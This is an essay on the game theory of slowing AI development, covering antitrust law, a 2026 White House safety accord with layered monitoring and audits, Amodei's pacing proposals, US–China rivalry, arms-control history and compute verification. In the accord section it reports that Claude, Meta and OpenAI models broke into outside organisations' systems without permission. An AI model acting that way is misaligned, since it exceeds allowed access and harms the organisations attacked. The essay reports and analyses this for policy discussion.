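Asking for a law is legally safer for AI companies than agreeing among themselves to slow development. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition, and a limit set by Congress would not be an agreement between rivals. AI companies therefore have a legal reason to ask the government for limits, whether or not they distrust one another, so their requests do not show that distrust is what stops them from making a deal themselves.

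In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered its question about safety cooperation opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which exchanges the government does not intend to challenge, but customers could still sue. A law exempting safety talks could prevent those lawsuits, but companies might then use the talks to discuss prices.

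### Who gains from going slower

Critics suspect that pacing would serve the companies that propose it. Trent writes that the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion market.

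Whether the limit protects the leader depends on which companies it slows. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and both are equally fast. If both halve their speed, the follower needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's present position. If the limit applies only to the most advanced models, only the leader halves its speed, and the follower catches up in a year. The leader would therefore give up much more by accepting the second rule.

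A leader can also be sincere about the danger and still benefit from a slowdown. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a large enough lead pauses out of self-interest, because it is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely. Anthropic's position in the race is a good reason to examine the terms it proposes, but it does not show that the warnings are false.

Developers outside the agreement are a harder problem. According to Axios, American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, as Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up. Once such a model is released, nobody can recall it or make everyone who runs it keep the safeguards.

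If the companies in an agreement work at half speed for a year, they reach dangerous capabilities six months later than they otherwise would, and an outsider that had been equally fast gains six months on them. Whatever speed they choose, each month gained for safety shortens their lead by a month. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That requires the lead to be longer than the delay, or the outsiders to slow down too. Outsiders might slow down without any agreement if they depend on copying the leaders' methods or on chips that the leaders' governments can withhold.

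### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had adopted "Super Intelligence" as his name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign.

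Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the accord, which commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems |
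| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the company's board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that somebody fixes the problems |

The promise about hacking followed incidents at three signatories. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. An internal team may not be enough to prevent such incidents. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The board committee and the outside auditor could make such warnings harder to ignore.

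The accord imposes no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that breaks its promise may lose some reputation, but the accord doesn't otherwise change its payoffs.

The accord is still stricter than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was in its early years, because it includes outside audits, but the auditors report to the company's own board. Chief executives in the nuclear industry learned how one another's plants compared, whereas an AI company that signed the accord does not have to show its rivals anything. The audits could therefore make each company safer without making its rivals trust it more. Judging by Gan's model, companies might even respond to better safety by going faster.

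The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and wrote that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The meetings could eventually matter more than the four layers, since they let rivals compare precautions and complain about one another. But Trump's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law, so lawyers may keep them from discussing speed.

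*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies showed no sign of expecting a slower market. OpenAI announced a range of more autonomous products that day and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A leaked document for Anthropic's share sale described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

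The US government would have to enforce a limit, but it has its own reasons to resist one. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and Trump vowed on the day of the signing not to "stifle" the technology. He also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

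### Amodei's proposals for a law

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. The first three resemble the accord, while the last two would limit the speed of development. A law could back these limits with penalties and avoid the antitrust problem. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei announced further voluntary steps towards the five principles.

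Amodei also explained how he thinks one company can make others more careful. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the prisoner's dilemma, this lowers T, because careless companies lose recruits. But losing a few recruits may matter less to a company than losing a year's lead.

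Amodei believes that this influence is stronger when Anthropic leads, and admits that leading also speeds up the field. A company that believes this has a reason to keep its lead even if every rival slows down, so its motive is temptation rather than distrust. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Only five months earlier, however, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible.

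In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, slowing down will give researchers more time, but that may not be enough.

### Withholding a discovery together

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. According to the companies, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed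 the discovery was new and valid.

Two rivals had therefore agreed to withhold the methods, though no law required it. The payoffs help explain why this was easier than pacing. Suppose that publishing the methods would do 10 units of damage to each company, since both rely on secure systems, and would bring 2 units of scientific credit, which the companies would share if both published.

| Cryptography game | Other withholds | Other publishes |
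|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0, 0 | −10, −8 |
| Publish | −8, −10 | −9, −9 |

With these invented numbers, the game is a stag hunt, and each company needs to be only about 11 per cent confident that the other will stay quiet. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the credit were worth more than the damage. In a race for AGI, however, the prize for breaking away could be enormous.

Neither company had to slow its research to keep the secret, and each would know at once if the other published, whereas a company that secretly sped up its research could go unnoticed for months. The legal risk was also lower, since American antitrust authorities had announced in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Security researchers also already customarily warn those at risk before they publish.

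A third developer could find the same weaknesses and publish them, much as an outsider could undermine a pacing agreement. But keeping the weaknesses secret matters less as organisations move to the newer standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. A pacing agreement, by contrast, would have to last until safety research caught up with AI capabilities, and nobody knows when that will be.

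## Distrust between the United States and China, and the record of arms control

AI companies can ask their government for a rule that binds them all. The United States and China have no higher authority to ask, so they would have to enforce any agreement themselves.

The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem in the nuclear arms race, which scholars usually modelled as a prisoner's dilemma. They competed for four decades even though the Soviet Union had no private arms makers, so such a race does not need capitalists on both sides.

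### Two sides that each preferred to disarm

The psychologist Scott Plous doubted this model in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985). He drew on surveys of the US Senate and of people standing in for Soviet political elites, as well as public declarations by both governments. He concluded that the superpowers were in a "perceptual dilemma", in which the two sides see different payoffs and neither sees the true ones.

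Plous (1993) argued in *The Nuclear Arms Race* that each side in the arms race likes mutual disarmament best and most fears disarming while the other arms, but thinks the other would most like to arm alone.

Suppose each government gets 4 if both disarm, 3 if it arms alone, 2 if both arm and 0 if it disarms alone. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. If each wrongly believes that the other would get 5 by arming alone, it expects the other to arm whatever it does itself. Both therefore arm and get 2. Each sees the other arm, as it expected, so neither discovers its mistake.

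The surveys are only moderately good evidence that this happened. Stand-ins cannot show what the Soviet leadership wanted, and senators have the same reason as anyone else to describe their own side's aims as peaceful. In a later Australian survey, members of parliament, business people, soldiers and peace groups more often saw the superpowers in a prisoner's dilemma than in a perceptual one, though they too were judging from outside.

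If Plous was right, a cooperative opening should help. An experiment in Plous (1987) compared matching the other player's moves from the start with matching them after a period of unconditional cooperation. The cooperative opening worked better in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, where the other player can exploit it.

More recent experiments suggest that national rivalry can itself produce this kind of fear. In *War or Peace?*, people who saw two great powers as rivals were more willing to strike first at citizens of the other country. Their motive was mainly defensive, even among Chinese and Japanese participants who were prejudiced against each other.

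### Which games past arms races resembled

In *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), Downs, Rocke and Siverson examine arms races that did not end in war, such as those between Britain and France from 1840 to 1866 and between Argentina and Chile from 1890 to 1902. They exclude the game of chicken because it is too unstable to explain years of continual arming. They treat the stag hunt as an important special case, and note that poor information can cause a race in some games where well-informed rivals would not race. They also describe each country's preferences separately, since one side may be in a prisoner's dilemma while the other is in a deadlock.

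The disarmament talks of 1955 show how hard it is to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a deadlock. By May of that year, the Soviet Union and the Western powers were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, concluded from declassified documents that the game was a deadlock, because the US government did not want an agreement at the time. One of these documents, a memorandum from the defence secretary to President Eisenhower, became fully public only in 1989.

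Evangelista blames domestic pressures to arm, which tit for tat leaves out because it treats each state as a single player. A government that does not want a deal also has a motive to dismiss friendly gestures. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that he would rather have them on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

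Governments can also misjudge how many weapons a rival has. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, spy satellites had helped the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. There had been no gap, and *A perilous sense of security* describes the American missile force as dominant for many years after 1957.

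The United States continued its build-up after learning the truth and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union expanded its own force, probably partly in response, and from 1969 it had more land-based missiles than the United States, so the scare probably helped to create the rival that Americans had feared. This episode does not show which game the two sides were in, because overestimating a rival's arsenal makes holding back look more dangerous in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

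### A treaty without inspectors and a treaty with them

In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without waiting for an agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned countries from developing, making or storing such weapons. It provided no inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

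The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior scientists, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited their former weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. Soviet leaders may have known that the United States had stopped and used the supposed American threat to motivate their scientists, which would make this a case of simple temptation. But without inspections, even a Soviet leader who wanted to comply could not have confirmed that the United States was complying.

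The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could visit former bases at short notice. Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

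Inspections made it possible to trust the treaty, but they do not explain why the Soviet Union wanted it. In 1981 the United States offered to cancel missiles it had not yet deployed if the Soviet Union scrapped those it already had. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, rejected this the next year as one-sided. "We are not naive people," he said, as Time magazine reported. The Soviet Union agreed to the treaty after both its payoffs and its leader had changed. From late 1983 the United States deployed its missiles in Europe, which made mutual armament worse for Moscow, and in 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev came to power with different aims.

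The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire such missiles. China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, citing Russia's breach, though its officials were also worried about China. American intelligence had detected the suspected cheating, but no authority could punish it, and the treaty did not restrain China.

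*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a satisfactory template for controlling military AI, but nuclear arms control has itself weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing say and do

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The administration wrote that it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" and promised to remove regulations that stood in the way. The plan also called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but it did not propose slowing development. In September 2026 President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

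China's government talks more about cooperation. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and that September a Chinese framework on AI safety listed loss of control among the risks. These statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that would slow the leader.

The two governments agreed on one narrow point in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other complies, but each has good reason to keep its own launch decisions in human hands, whatever the other does. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would follow such a rule. A weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike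 might want to automate its response, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

Since October 2022 the United States has also banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. American officials call the controls defensive and Chinese officials call them containment, which makes them a good example of the security dilemma. The two sides' views of Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, follow the same pattern. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that both governments think the arrangement that has kept the peace there is under strain, and that each blames the other.

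Chip controls may slow China down, but they may also lead it to spend more on computing power. Downs and colleagues analyse a similar problem, in which one side builds defences that make each enemy weapon 10 per cent less effective. The enemy may buy fewer weapons because they are worse value, or more because it needs more of them to achieve the same effect. Suppose that controls raise China's cost of computing power by 10 per cent. Its spending falls by 6.5 per cent if it then buys 15 per cent less computing power, but rises by 4.5 per cent if it buys only 5 per cent less. A government that sees AI as vital to its security is more likely to make the smaller cut and spend more.

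The United States has not applied its export controls consistently. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to sell such chips to its rival, and Rendall and colleagues take the deal as a sign that the US government is not always racing.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse. That may be true, but the rules would also help China protect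 a technological lead.

Britain hopes to bring the United States and China into a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he plans to pursue when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to his office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks will matter most, because a compact that left each government to report on itself would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention.

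### Whether China is racing to AGI

American arguments for racing usually assume that China is racing too, or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a country to be racing to AGI if its main aim in developing advanced AI is to reach AGI before others. Under this definition, a country can invest heavily in AI without racing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons. They accept, however, that it could include an arms race in military AI.

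Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not, at least in public, talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's main AI policy of August 2025 also fits this view, since it set targets for how widely industries and the public should use AI but none for reaching AGI. In the same year, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, which would be a strange decision if the government were racing to build superintelligence.

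The evidence on the other side comes mostly from companies. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has said since it was founded in 2023 that its goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. China's government has also aimed since 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government's public silence about AGI is weak evidence of restraint, since the Soviet Union was also silent about its germ weapons. The draft export controls, published in the same month as the paper by Rendall and colleagues, weaken their point about the lack of technology controls.

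On balance, the public evidence does not show that China's government is racing to AGI in the sense that American arguments assume, though it does show that Chinese companies could take part in such a race if the government decided to join one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. American leaders who justify racing by pointing to the possibility that China will race are therefore making that possibility more likely.

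Companies can strengthen or weaken this distrust. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the American technology industry. AI companies that want less regulation benefit if politicians believe in a close race, but Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, benefits if politicians do not believe in one. States can also distrust each other without any influence from companies, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969.

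### What inspectors could check

Verification does not have to be perfect to change the game. Suppose that the two governments have the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and agree to hold back. If one cheats, the other discovers it in time with probability d and starts racing as well, so both get P. Cheating on an honest partner is then worth (1 − d)T + dP, which is less than R if

d > (T − R) / (T − P).

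This is the same fraction as the threshold for patience in a repeated game, and here it is 0.5. Inspection also protects the honest side, which gets P instead of S whenever it detects cheating in time.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Value of cheating on an honest partner | Trust needed to keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 2.6 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.8 | 14% |
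| 95% | 1.2 | 3% |

Inspection turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if it catches more than 50 per cent of cheats in time. Above that threshold, better inspection reduces the trust that each side needs. But if AGI gave its first owner lasting dominance, T, the payoff for cheating while the other side complies, might be 101 instead of 5. Inspectors would then have to catch more than 98 per cent of cheats in time.

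Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to check. The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare factory records with the number of chips at each declared site. The American Action Plan suggested using features that reveal a chip's location to keep chips out of the wrong countries. An arms control agreement could use the same features, but they would have to work better than today's controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that people were probably smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News.

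Inspectors would find it much harder to tell what the chips were doing. The same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the two uses look similar from outside. Inspectors with access to the chips' records could learn more, but they might also learn trade and military secrets. When the United States rejected an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, it gave this kind of risk as one of its reasons.

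Ideas are even harder to inspect. A better training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads, and a thief can carry a finished model away on a handful of disks. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today and the number needed fell by two thirds each year, about 3,700 would be enough after three years. An agreement based on counting chips could therefore delay dangerous training, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

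Negotiators can make inspection easier by choosing a simple rule. The INF Treaty banned certain missiles outright, so finding even one after 1991 proved a violation. A limit on numbers would have required inspectors to find and count every missile. Similarly, a ban on all training runs above a certain size would be easier to check than an agreement to develop AI at half speed.

Governments did not know how to verify nuclear agreements at first either. At early talks in Geneva on keeping nuclear fuel out of weapons, the American delegation proposed marking the fuel with radioactive tracers, an idea it had drafted at short notice in a hotel room. According to *Negotiating Verification*, the talks found no technical solution, but experts from different countries discussed inspection and auditing together for the first time. American and Chinese scientists could start similar work on AI before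 their governments agree to any limit. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety might succeed even if all other cooperation fails. Both countries would be safer if whoever built superintelligence first knew how to control it.
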